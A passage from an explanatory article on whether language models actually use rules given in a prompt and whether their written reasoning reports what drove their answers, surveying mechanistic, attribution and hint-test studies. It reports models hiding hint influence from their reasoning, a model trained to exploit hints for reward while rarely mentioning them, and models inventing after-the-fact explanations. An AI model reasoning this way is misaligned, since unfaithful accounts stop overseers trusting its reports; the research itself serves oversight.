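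These results are much better than GPT-4o's on the contradictory premises, but the tasks are not directly comparable. A validity question requires the model to set its beliefs aside, and the premises contain everything it needs. The doctor's question about metformin doesn't require the model to ignore what it believes, and it doesn't contain all the information needed to answer it.

A similar test in biology replaces the real gene names in an argument with invented ones, so that the model can't use what it has learned about those genes. If accuracy holds, the model was probably relying on the stated premises. Wysocka, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) studied biomedical syllogisms in *SylloBio-NLI* and concluded that models prioritize the knowledge in the prompt over their background knowledge. That is encouraging for a scientist who wants a model to reason from new findings, although a research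 paper states its premises far less neatly than a syllogism does.

A model can also follow a stated rule too closely. In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) had four models play rock-paper-scissors and choose an opponent, Sam or Alex, before each round. For the first 40 rounds, choosing Sam gave a 70% chance of winning. The odds then reversed without warning, making Alex the better choice for the next 40. In some runs, the prompt included the statement that Sam was not very good at the game, which was true at first but misleading after the reversal.

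The stated rule made all four models slower to respond when the results changed, an effect the researchers call rule-based insensitivity. The effect was stronger in GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast than in Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Letting the models reason longer had different effects in different models, so it was not a reliable fix. Psychologists have long observed the same rigidity in people who are given a rule instead of learning from experience.

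In this game, the statement about Sam influenced the models' choices, so a model that cited it could have been giving its real reason. But after round 40 it was a bad reason, and the model had the evidence against it. The metformin prompt could fail the same way if the doctor accidentally typed a limit of 3 instead of 30. A model with a rule-dependence rate near 100% would approve the drug and correctly explain that 25 is above 3. A model that relied more on its stored knowledge might catch the mistake.

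## How a rule in the prompt reaches the output inside the model

Editing a rule and comparing the answers can show that the rule has no effect, but not why. If a model still advises against metformin after the doctor lowers the limit to 20, it may have failed to take in the new limit, or the new limit may have made "yes" more likely but not enough to change the answer. Researchers can tell these cases apart in models with public parameters, because they can read and change the numbers inside the model while it runs.

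### The route from the rule to the next token

A Transformer processes text in a series of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text, and every layer adds to the numbers in that list. After the last layer, the model computes its next-token probabilities from the list at the final position.

Attention is the only operation in a layer that brings in information from earlier positions; the others work on one position at a time. Information about the 30 in the metformin rule can therefore reach the position where the model writes its verdict only through attention, either directly or through positions in between.

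The output of attention is a sum with a term for each earlier token, so researchers can pick out the terms that come from the rule. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, define a rule's contribution to one layer in this way:

*B = Σ α · V · W*

The sum runs over the rule's tokens. *α* is the attention weight on a token, *V* is the information the layer reads from it, and *W* is a matrix that converts this information into the form the residual stream uses. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel with different weights, and *B* is the sum of their results.

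### Prompts that differ only in the rule

Chen and colleagues studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in what the rule said. In one pair, the first prompt asked for the answer in JSON and the second asked for a bulleted list. Both prompts have a rule in the same place, so the comparison avoids a problem with the removal test, which deletes a hint along with the rule.

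The researchers recorded the residual stream at the end of each prompt and subtracted the second recording from the first. The difference captures how the rule's content had changed the model's internal state before it wrote anything. They then added this difference to the model's internal state while running it on the second prompt. In 98% of cases, averaged over the three models, the next token became the one the model would have chosen under the first rule. Adding a difference from a mismatched rule had this effect in only 15% of cases.

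So the models had usually encoded the rule in a form that later calculations could use. But the 98% figure covers only the first token after the prompt. For a rule requiring JSON, that token could be just an opening brace, and the rest of the response could still break the rule.

### The score shift

To measure a rule's influence on a whole response, Chen and colleagues keep the response fixed and compute how probable it is under each prompt. The score shift is the difference between the two log probabilities:

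*Φ(y) = log p(y | original rule) − log p(y | altered rule)*

A positive *Φ* means that the original rule makes the response *y* more probable. Since a model writes one token at a time, *Φ* is also the sum of the shifts at each token, measured with the same preceding response text under both prompts. If the model instead wrote a separate response to each prompt, the two would soon diverge, and a difference at the tenth token could come from the first nine tokens instead of from the rule.

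With invented probabilities for a one-word answer, the metformin example looks like this:

| Answer | Probability with a limit of 30 | Probability with a limit of 20 | Score shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.98 | 0.70 | +0.34 |
| Yes | 0.02 | 0.30 | −2.71 |

Chen and colleagues take the shift for a response that follows the original rule and subtract the shift for one that breaks it, which gives 3.05 here. The rule clearly influences the model, although "no" is the more probable answer under both prompts.

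### Two conditions for influence

Chen and colleagues then worked out how much of each token's shift comes through the rule's contribution to attention. Suppose that the model is processing the altered prompt, and a researcher replaces the rule's contribution in each layer with the value it has under the original prompt. If the replacement is small, its effect on the score is roughly the size of the change multiplied by the slope, meaning how steeply the score responds to such a change. Walkers estimate a climb in the same way, from the steepness of the ground and the length of the next step. Adding up the layers gives a first-order decomposition:

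*score shift at one token = Σ (slope · change in B) + remainder*

Both the slope and the change are long lists of numbers, so each product also depends on whether they point in similar directions:

*slope · change in B = (size of slope) × (size of change) × cos(angle between them)*

Influence depends first on magnitude. A layer contributes little if the rule barely changes it or if the score barely responds to that change. In all three models, the change grew from the early layers to the late ones while the score's response per unit of change (the slope) shrank, so the product of the two was largest in the middle-to-late layers.

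The other condition is that the layers' contributions add up instead of cancelling. When a layer's cosine is negative, it shifts the score away from the response that follows the rule. If three layers contribute +2, +1.5 and +0.5, the total shift is 4. If they contribute +2, −1.5 and −0.4, the total is only 0.1, even though the rule has changed the model's internal state by a similar amount. A rule can therefore change the internal state substantially and still have little effect on the output.

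These conditions apply only to the part of the influence that the sum captures, and the remainder could be large. Chen and colleagues tested the estimate for rules by comparing it with the exact shift. The sizes of the estimated and exact shifts had a median rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 across the tokens of a response. The estimate was less reliable for the overall direction, which it got right for 91% of responses in Llama but only 77% in Qwen. In a separate test that used exact substitutions instead of slopes, the rule's direct contribution accounted for 74% to 88% of its total effect.

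### Suppressing and amplifying a rule

Chen and colleagues next changed the rule's contribution while the models were writing. They focused on key choices, the tokens that determine whether a response follows the rule, such as the name of a field in a JSON answer. They started with choices the models had got right and reduced the rule's contribution to zero. As a control, they did the same to other text in the prompt.

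| Model | Key choices that changed: rule suppressed | Key choices that changed: other text suppressed | Task success: rule suppressed | Task success: other text suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 17% | 22% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 78% | 32% | 32% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 26% | 29% | 87% |

This is good evidence that the rule helped produce those choices. Suppressing any text disturbs the model somewhat. After allowing for this, the effect specific to the rule is 45 to 67 percentage points, depending on the model.

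The effect also had something like a threshold. Reducing the contribution by a quarter did not weaken Qwen's typical preference for the correct token, but reducing it by half removed that preference.

Chen and colleagues then tested natural failures, where a model had broken the rule without any interference. They added the rule's contribution back at the key choice, using up to 16 times its normal strength, but this repaired none of the key choices in any of the three models.

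Before amplification, the log probability of the correct token was typically 14.6 below that of its strongest competitor, which made the competitor about two million times more probable. At 16 times the normal strength, the gap was still 11.7, or a factor of about 120,000. If the gap kept closing at that rate, it would reach zero at about 80 times the normal strength, but the approximation is unlikely to hold that far.

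Failures to use evidence were easier to repair. When a model had stated a fact that contradicted a passage in the prompt, the typical gap was only 3.0, and doubling the strength of the added contribution repaired 44% of the choices. Some failures to apply a rule could also be repaired. When the models had to infer a simpler rule from labelled examples, such as which label to give a positive film review, the strongest amplification repaired 22.5% of failed choices, while random changes of the same size repaired none.

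Chen and colleagues explain the difference mainly by the size of the gap. The direction of the rule's contribution may also matter. Amplification can only strengthen what the rule's tokens already contribute, so it won't help if the model has misinterpreted the rule. In Qwen, adding the rule's contribution once at normal strength slightly widened the gap.

### A visible rule that has no effect

A doctor who sees the metformin limit in the prompt knows that the model received it, and these results suggest that the model probably also represented it. This doesn't show that the limit influenced the verdict, and even if it did, the limit may not have been decisive.

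Writing a rule in capitals or repeating it is the closest a user can get to amplification. The experiments give little reason to expect this to work when the model has a strong tendency toward a different output, but they don't rule it out, because new wording, unlike amplification, can change how the model interprets a rule.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) contains a small example of an ineffective instruction. The prompt asked how long some workers would need to finish a puzzle, and told the model to report a smaller number than the one it calculated. The model gave the correct number in all five attempts, and deleting the instruction changed none of the answers. Deleting the instruction about converting units instead changed all five. Four of the new answers were 60, the unconverted result, and the other was 30, which seems to follow the instruction to report a smaller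 number. So an instruction that had no visible effect in one prompt could still affect an answer after another part of the prompt changed.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave models prompts containing two contradictory sources, one of them designated as primary. The models preferred the primary source's answer in only 28% to 35% of cases, compared with 20% to 26% when the prompt contained neither claim. Suppressing the primary source's contribution clearly made its answer less probable, so the source did influence the models, but usually not enough to determine their choice.

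How much a model attends to a rule doesn't show how the rule affects the output. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports that attention to the tokens stating the user's constraints was higher in failed responses than in successful ones, especially towards the end. An attention weight measures how much a position draws on a token, but not what information it takes from that token or whether the information helps produce the right answer.

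### Context attribution

Matched prompts show the influence of one chosen rule, while context attribution estimates how much each part of a prompt contributed to an output. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) introduced the problem under that name in *ContextCite*. They distinguish sources that caused a statement from sources that merely support it, much as Wallat and colleagues distinguish faithful citations from correct ones.

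ContextCite removes about half the sentences in the context at random and computes how probable the original response still is. It does this for a number of random selections, often 32, then fits a simple formula that predicts the response's log-odds from which sentences remain. Each sentence's weight in the formula is its attribution score. A few dozen rounds can be enough even for a context of 98 sentences, because usually only a handful of them matter.

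Cohen-Wang and colleagues validated the scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the probability of the response fell. They also tested whether the scores could predict the effects of removing new random sets of sentences. ContextCite matched or outperformed the alternatives on both tests. When the context contained a hidden malicious instruction and the model followed it, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

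Later methods need fewer runs of the model. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) trained a method that uses attention weights to predict the effect of removing parts of the prompt. Averaging the weights of all the heads was unreliable, but learning which heads to use worked about as well as ContextCite does with many removals.

The strongest recent results come from the method in *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the full prompt and once with a neutral token in place of every word under study. It then divides the difference in the response's log probability among those words. A word's score is positive if it made the response more likely and negative if it made the response less likely.

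Like the first-order decomposition, DeltaTrace works backwards through the model. It uses the slope of the straight line between the two values that occurred, rather than the slope at a single point, which can mislead when the change is large. Using the line's slope makes the scores add up exactly to the measured difference.

DeltaTrace's scores add up to the exact total, but individual scores can still be wrong. When two quantities change together, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally, which is a convention. SHAP's scores also add up exactly and can still mislead, as in the two-feature model from Létoffé and colleagues. Liang and colleagues therefore also tested DeltaTrace's rankings by deletion, comparing it with six other methods on Qwen3-8B across 13 sets of retrieval and reasoning tasks, with 1,243 examples in all. DeltaTrace had the best result on 10 of the 13 sets by one deletion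 measure. In tasks with known evidence hidden among distractors, its top-ranked tokens also included 6 to 24 percentage points more of that evidence than those of FlashTrace, another recent method.

### When the model already knows the rule

These validation tests all measure influence by the effect of removing text, so a low score for the metformin rule is as ambiguous as an unchanged answer after the doctor deletes the rule.

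*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared four attribution methods before and after training three open models on a set of cybersecurity documents. The training let the researchers know which material each model had stored. The passages in the prompt stayed the same, but their rankings changed a great deal, with agreement of only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

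Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to sort passages into those the models had seen in training and those that were new. No method did noticeably better than guessing, although ContextCite still did well on the standard test of predicting the effect of removing text. The sorting test is somewhat unfair because the methods were not designed for it, and because a model may still have used the prompt's copy of a passage it had seen in training. But the experiment does show that a doctor can't tell from a low score whether a rule was irrelevant or merely redundant. Trinh and colleagues did not test DeltaTrace, but it has the same ambiguity because it also compares a prompt with and without the text.

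The score shift is better suited to a rule the model already knows, because an altered limit of 20 conflicts with the limit the model has stored. The same caution applies to the score shift as to a rule-dependence rate.

The text of a response can also hide a rule's influence. If the model has already written "25 is below 30", that sentence may lead it to answer "no" even after a researcher removes the rule. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) points out that existing methods ignored influence that passes through earlier generated tokens, and proposes tracing it step by step. Scoring the reasoning and the answer together, as DeltaTrace can, also helps.

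### Larger and closed models

Chen and colleagues' three models are small and old by current standards, and their main experiments used rules about format, which items to select, and what to include or omit. None of these rules required a model to compare a patient's value with a limit or to set aside medical guidance it had learned. The results show that a model can represent a rule and still break it, but the percentages may not carry over to a larger model given a hospital protocol. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns more generally that an analysis of a model's internals may find one real pathway and miss others, and that an intervention that works in one model may fail in another.

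Attribution methods also differ in how accurate they are guaranteed to be. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) note in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that existing shortcuts have no formal accuracy guarantee and can fail when parts of a prompt interact. Their own method estimates the effect of removing each token to within a chosen error, and the number of model runs it needs does not grow with prompt length. The guarantee depends on a mathematical assumption about how smoothly the model responds as tokens fade out, and they tested it on a model with only one billion parameters.

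A hospital that uses a commercial model usually can't apply these internal methods. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, tried a substitute. They gave small open models a record of what a closed model had read and done, and used the small models' internals to estimate which earlier step an action, such as cancelling a flight booking, was based on. With another language model to settle disagreements, the system matched human-checked labels 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best commercial model asked to analyse the record. Liu and colleagues state that their method does not trace causes inside the model that acted. It could direct an auditor to the policy that probably justified a cancellation, but the closed model might have cancelled the booking for another reason.

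## Whether the written reasoning reports the knowledge that was used

Most doctors will see only a model's written reasoning, not its internal workings, and have to decide whether to trust that reasoning as an account of what produced the answer. The reasoning can mislead them in two ways.

An omitted influence changes the answer but isn't mentioned in the reasoning. Suppose the metformin prompt also contains a note that a senior colleague favours the drug. If the note switches the model's answer to "yes" but the reasoning discusses only the patient's blood sugar, a reader can't tell that the note mattered. An unused citation is the opposite error, and the one the sceptics fear. The model quotes the doctor's limit of 30, but that rule didn't affect its answer.

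Most experiments look for influences that the written reasoning omits, which are easier to study because researchers can plant them. The claim about domain knowledge depends at least as much on whether the model used the rules it cites, because answers usually do mention the doctor's rule. A model could mention every planted influence and still cite rules it hadn't used.

### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues (2023) popularized the standard test for whether written reasoning omits something that influenced the answer in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased prompts towards particular answers, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the answers to the solved examples in a pattern. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these features systematically changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations never mentioned them.

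In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on newer reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so a detailed explanation was not necessarily complete. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

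### Twelve models and six hints

Young extended the test to 12 models with downloadable parameters. For each of 498 academic questions, Young picked a wrong answer at random as the target. Each model answered once without a hint and once with each hint, and a hint counted as influential if the model switched to the target. Only those cases entered the score:

*acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers*

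Five of the hints were sentences or tags in the prompt. The sixth moved the target to option A, and Young excluded it from the main rates because it left no wording to look for. Two methods scored the same reasoning. One searched for telltale phrases and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The other had Claude Sonnet 4 judge every case.

| Content of the hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
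|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours the target | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The model chose the target before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Tags give the target as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects the target | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives the target | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

As judged by Sonnet, the rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. The rate could also vary widely between hints for the same model. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader hint 96.4% of the time and the professor hint 24.2%. A hospital therefore can't apply one figure for its model to every kind of information in a prompt.

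Some of the "influenced" answers may have changed for reasons other than the hint, since Young had no control that reworded the prompt without adding one. Moving the target to option A produced 186 switches, about 3% of runs. If any small change to a prompt causes that many, the hint may not have caused more than a quarter of the 650 switches in the second row, and the reasoning in those cases would have no influence to acknowledge. The rows with thousands of cases would be affected much less.

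All these hints pointed to wrong answers, but a doctor's rule is usually right. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern extends to rules, a model could often use a correct rule without mentioning it, and tests with misleading hints would understate how often this happens.

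A reader who sees only the final answer is much less likely to see the hint acknowledged. In a rough count of keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the models to select one option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a hospital that stores only the final answers loses most of the acknowledgements.

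### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

The two totals in the table differ by 12.9 percentage points, although both come from the same text. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) attributes most of the difference to what each method counts. The phrase search accepts any mention of the hint, while the Sonnet judge decides whether the reasoning treats the hint as a reason for the answer.

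Suppose a model notes that a Stanford professor favours option B, works through the chemistry, and concludes that the answer is B. The phrase search counts the hint as acknowledged, but the Sonnet judge may not, because the text presents the chemistry as the reason. For the professor hint, 883 cases passed the phrase search and panel but failed with the judge, and the reverse happened in only 2.

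The choice of method can also change how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by the other, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% and 74.8% in Young's data, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study, which used different hints and possibly a different version of the model. Young recommends that researchers report a range from several methods instead of a single figure.

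The metformin answer would pass under either method, because it mentions the rule and presents it as the reason for refusing. But both methods rely only on the text. In the hint test, the switch to the target answer shows that the hint had an influence. The doctor has only one answer, so there is no switch to observe.

### Reasoning that carries a hint without naming it

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A few sentences can't describe everything that happens in a large network. Reasoning that omits the hint can still report steps that helped produce the answer.

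Zaman and Srivastava first experimented on three small models with three kinds of hint. By the usual test, the reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint influenced the answer. They then replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots and asked for the answer again. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so the reasoning had affected those answers. A different test, which involved training a model to forget individual reasoning steps, found useful steps in at least half of the eligible cases for one model.

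They also sampled each model's reasoning 128 times per question, to see whether a hint missing from one version would turn up in another. Their measure is the chance that at least one of *k* samples mentions it:

*faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)*

Here *n* is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those that mention the hint, and *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. For hints in tags or visual markers, extra samples barely raised the value for any of the three.

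A score of 0.9 with 16 samples can mean that each answer has only a 13.4% chance of mentioning the hint, because 1 − 0.866¹⁶ ≈ 0.9. Each extra sample also gives the judge another chance to produce a false positive, which can inflate the score. Zaman and Srivastava report that only 36% of the mentions their judge detected were real, and that it detected only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the three-dots and forgetting tests on reasoning that contained no hint words, and those findings held.

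Their best argument uses causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes from a hint to an answer. The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when researchers add the hint but keep the original reasoning. The indirect effect is the change when they leave out the hint but substitute the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it. These invented figures apply the method to the colleague's note:

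| Prompt | Reasoning | Probability of "yes" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the note | Written without the note | 0.02 | |
| With the note | Written without the note | 0.10 | Direct effect: 0.08 |
| Without the note | Written after seeing the note | 0.60 | Indirect effect: 0.58 |

In this case, most of the note's influence passes through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the note. The note might have led the model to focus on blood sugar and ignore the kidneys. Zaman and Srivastava looked only at reasoning that didn't mention the professor hint, and found that the hint had an indirect effect in all three small models on all three tasks. When tags in the prompt gave the answer, the direct effect was usually larger.

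This is a good reason not to dismiss written reasoning. But the doctor wanted to know which knowledge the model had used, and the reasoning still wouldn't mention the colleague's note. Someone checking the reasoning could find a bad argument about blood sugar without learning where the argument came from.

### The completeness condition

Hint tests need a new hint for every kind of influence. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, look for a more general test by asking whether the prompt's influence passes through the written reasoning. Where *P* is the prompt, *C* the written reasoning and *A* the answer, they want the influence to follow the path *P → C → A*, with no shortcut from *P* to *A*. They set three conditions:

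- **Sufficiency:** *H(A | C)* is low. Once someone knows the reasoning, little uncertainty about the answer remains.
- **Completeness:** *I(P; A | C) ≈ 0*. Once someone knows the reasoning, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer.
- **Necessity:** *A* depends causally on *C*. Changing the reasoning changes the answer.

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Completeness can also be written as a difference:

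*I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)*

Suppose the model writes that the patient's eGFR is 25, that this is below the limit of 30, and that metformin is therefore contraindicated. This reasoning is complete, because someone who reads only it can predict the "no", and also reading the prompt wouldn't improve the prediction. Now suppose the model answers "no" because of the limit, but writes only that the patient is elderly and has several other conditions. A reader would then need the prompt to predict the answer, because the rule affected the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

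Jia and colleagues estimate this shortcut by stopping the answer from attending to the prompt and measuring how much its probabilities change. Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 0.98 with both the prompt and the reasoning available. If hiding the prompt lowers that to 0.95, their score for the shortcut is about 0.01. If it lowers it to 0.50, the score is about 0.60. A doctor whose software can hold the written reasoning fixed could try a similar test by changing only the limit in the prompt to 20. A different answer would show that the rule was affecting the answer without going through the written reasoning.

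Completeness can't detect when the reasoning cites a rule the model didn't use. If the model refuses because of stored knowledge, the rule in the prompt adds no information about the answer, so its shortcut score is zero and the reasoning passes. Necessity can't detect this either, because the sentence "25 is below 30" may be essential to the answer even if the 30 came from training. The three conditions cover only the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, not stored knowledge. Finding out where the 30 came from still requires a counterfactual rule and a check that the reasoning changes along with the answer.

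The measurements also have problems. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 54.3% of the time. Measures based on entropy, and on how sensitive the answer was to small changes in each token, ranked the two models in the same order. One masking measure of necessity reversed the order, and the masking score for completeness became unreliable when a model was nearly certain of its answer. With only two models, a measure that ranked them at random would get the order right half the time. The comparison also uses acknowledgement of the hint as its standard, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

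Their training results are more encouraging. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic with a professor's guess in the prompt. The guess was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to follow the guess even when it was wrong, but seldom mentioned it in its reasoning. They then changed the training so that only the positions containing the reasoning directly adjusted the parameters. The model mentioned the guess much more often and did better when the guess was wrong. A larger model trained this way on mathematics without hints still followed wrong hints about as often as an ordinarily trained one, but its reasoning reflected the hint in about 90% of those cases. Developers could therefore use this method to make influences that the reasoning would otherwise omit easier to see, but a doctor writing a prompt cannot use it.

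### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Researchers can look for cited knowledge that a model didn't use by cutting or altering its reasoning and checking whether the answer stays the same. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) gave three recent open models mathematics, logic and science questions, cut off the reasoning after each sentence, and made the model answer immediately. The model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. On average the jump came near the middle of the reasoning, but it typically came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for Gemma 4 and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

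The reasoning that followed often appeared to question or retest the answer, but cutting it off made almost no difference. If the metformin rule first appears in such a passage, citing it there probably had little effect on the answer. In the earlier part, the models sometimes held one answer with confidence and then replaced it, so those steps did affect the result. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models keep most of their accuracy when researchers remove large parts of their reasoning.

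Scalena and colleagues also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard mathematics problems:

| Numbers changed | Answer unchanged: edits up to the jump | Answer unchanged: edits after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The edits before the jump did far more damage, but the comparison favours that result, because the model could still read the intact earlier part when the researchers edited the later part, whereas they removed the rest when they edited the earlier part. The later part also had some effect, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers.

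The study also left out questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning. That makes sense for studying how reasoning helps, but the metformin question is probably the kind it left out. On such a question, the model may settle on its answer before it writes the first sentence, and it could use nothing it cites.

Editing tests can also mislead because many of them detect where the answer is written down, as Garcia (2026) found in *The Last Word Often Wins*. When Garcia corrupted the last third of worked solutions to school mathematics problems, a small model's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed the closing line that stated the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the model had mostly been copying that line.

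When Garcia left the reasoning steps correct but put a wrong answer at the end, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. A model with 14 billion parameters followed it 30% of the time and one with 32 billion 1%, so the problem may be minor in large models. A test of the metformin citation on a small model should still delete the written verdict as well as the rule, because otherwise the model can copy "metformin is contraindicated" and the rule will look useless. The indirect effects that Zaman and Srivastava measured may have the same weakness, since reasoning written after a hint often states the hinted answer.

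An unchanged answer is also ambiguous because a model can detect and correct an error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes gave the right answer after reading corrupted reasoning, even when the researchers had hidden the question. Without the question, the models couldn't have solved the problem from scratch, so they must have used the corrupted reasoning and corrected it.

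### Comparing what matters with what the model mentions

Medical versions of these tests are rare. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes one by Afolabi and colleagues, which deletes single reasoning steps and checks whether the answer changes. The study was small and used multiple-choice questions. The review found no comparable test for free-text answers or for patients followed over time.

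*Walk the Talk?* (2025) estimates how much each concept in a medical question affects a model's answers, then compares this with the influence that the model's explanations imply. This method could detect both omitted influences, which are concepts that have a large effect but are missing from the explanations, and unused citations, which are concepts that are emphasized in the explanations but have no effect.

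On one question, the patient's mental status on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other concept, yet Claude's explanations never mentioned it. Across the medical questions, GPT-3.5's explanations scored 0.50 for agreement between how much each concept influenced the answers and how much the explanations implied it did, with a plausible range of 0.18 to 0.77. The newer models scored lower. These concepts were facts about patients, but the same comparison would need little change to work for a rule, as long as the rule's effect on the answer can be measured. That is hard when the model has already learned the rule.

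Getting the same answer when a model is asked again does not show that its written reasoning reports the knowledge it used. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) evaluated several models on 150 medical licensing questions and found that consistent answers and agreement between models can hide reasoning that differs or that a model constructed after reaching its answer.

### The arithmetic case

The clearest known example of a model describing a method it did not use comes from addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports an experiment tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model used parallel paths, one estimating the sum and another working out its last digit, which together gave 95.

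When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct and gives 95, so the researchers could tell that the model had used a different one only because they had looked inside it. Anthropic suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but learns to do the arithmetic separately.

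A model could learn to cite the metformin rule in the same way, because medical texts routinely give a kidney limit as the reason for withholding the drug. But the arithmetic example differs in that the school method wasn't in the prompt and the model gave its explanation after the answer. If it had written out the carrying first, those steps could have helped produce the 95.

In one case from the same research, the written steps matched the model's internal computation. The problem required the square root of 0.64, and the researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, inside the model. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model's written steps described a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. Given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and made up steps that would lead to it. Anthropic warns that its tools capture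 only part of the computation even on short prompts, so failing to find a trace is weaker evidence than finding one.

Fuellen, Jarchow and Põder (2026) conclude in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine* that doctors and researchers should treat a model's account of itself as a hypothesis. They did this for their own paper, asking GPT-o1 to explain how such models behave and then checking its suggestions against published studies.

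### Varying the knowledge in the prompt

Nobody seems to have published a study that varies the domain knowledge in a prompt and measures whether the written reasoning becomes more faithful. The closest studies either vary something other than domain knowledge or measure something other than faithfulness.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested two changes to the prompt on DeepSeek-V3.2. On 100 questions about whether a text was positive or negative, telling the model to explain why each step was necessary made it write more steps, but the paper's measure of how much the answer depended on those steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. Asking for the main signs of sentiment one by one raised the measure from 11.9% to 20.6%, while accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. Two prompts on one model are too little evidence for the paper's conclusion that faithfulness depends on the model and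 not the prompt, especially since one of the prompts made a difference.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) edited models' intermediate results and checked whether their final answers followed the edits. More detailed instructions about how to reason can help, but not reliably. They raised one model's score from 0.46 to 0.62 on a fact-checking task, lowered another model's from 0.27 to 0.17 on a second task, and left most models' scores unchanged on a third.

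Two other studies address related questions. *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) improved grounding with a new prompting method that made explanations follow a textbook more closely. *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors* had small models classify patients from clinical records. It counted unfaithful shortcuts in their reasoning and separately measured how changes to the prompt affected accuracy. DeepSeek's accuracy changed least, but its responses consistently contained many of these shortcuts, so stable accuracy was not evidence of faithful reasoning.

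The missing experiment would give a model the same patients with and without a rule in the prompt. In each condition, it would count how often the written reasoning omits something that influenced the answer and how often it cites something that didn't. Adding the rule could plausibly reduce the omissions, because the prompt would supply clear wording for what the model was using. It could also increase the unused citations, because a model that could already reach the answer without the rule might cite it anyway.

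## Whether an inferred mechanism comes from the data or from the prompt

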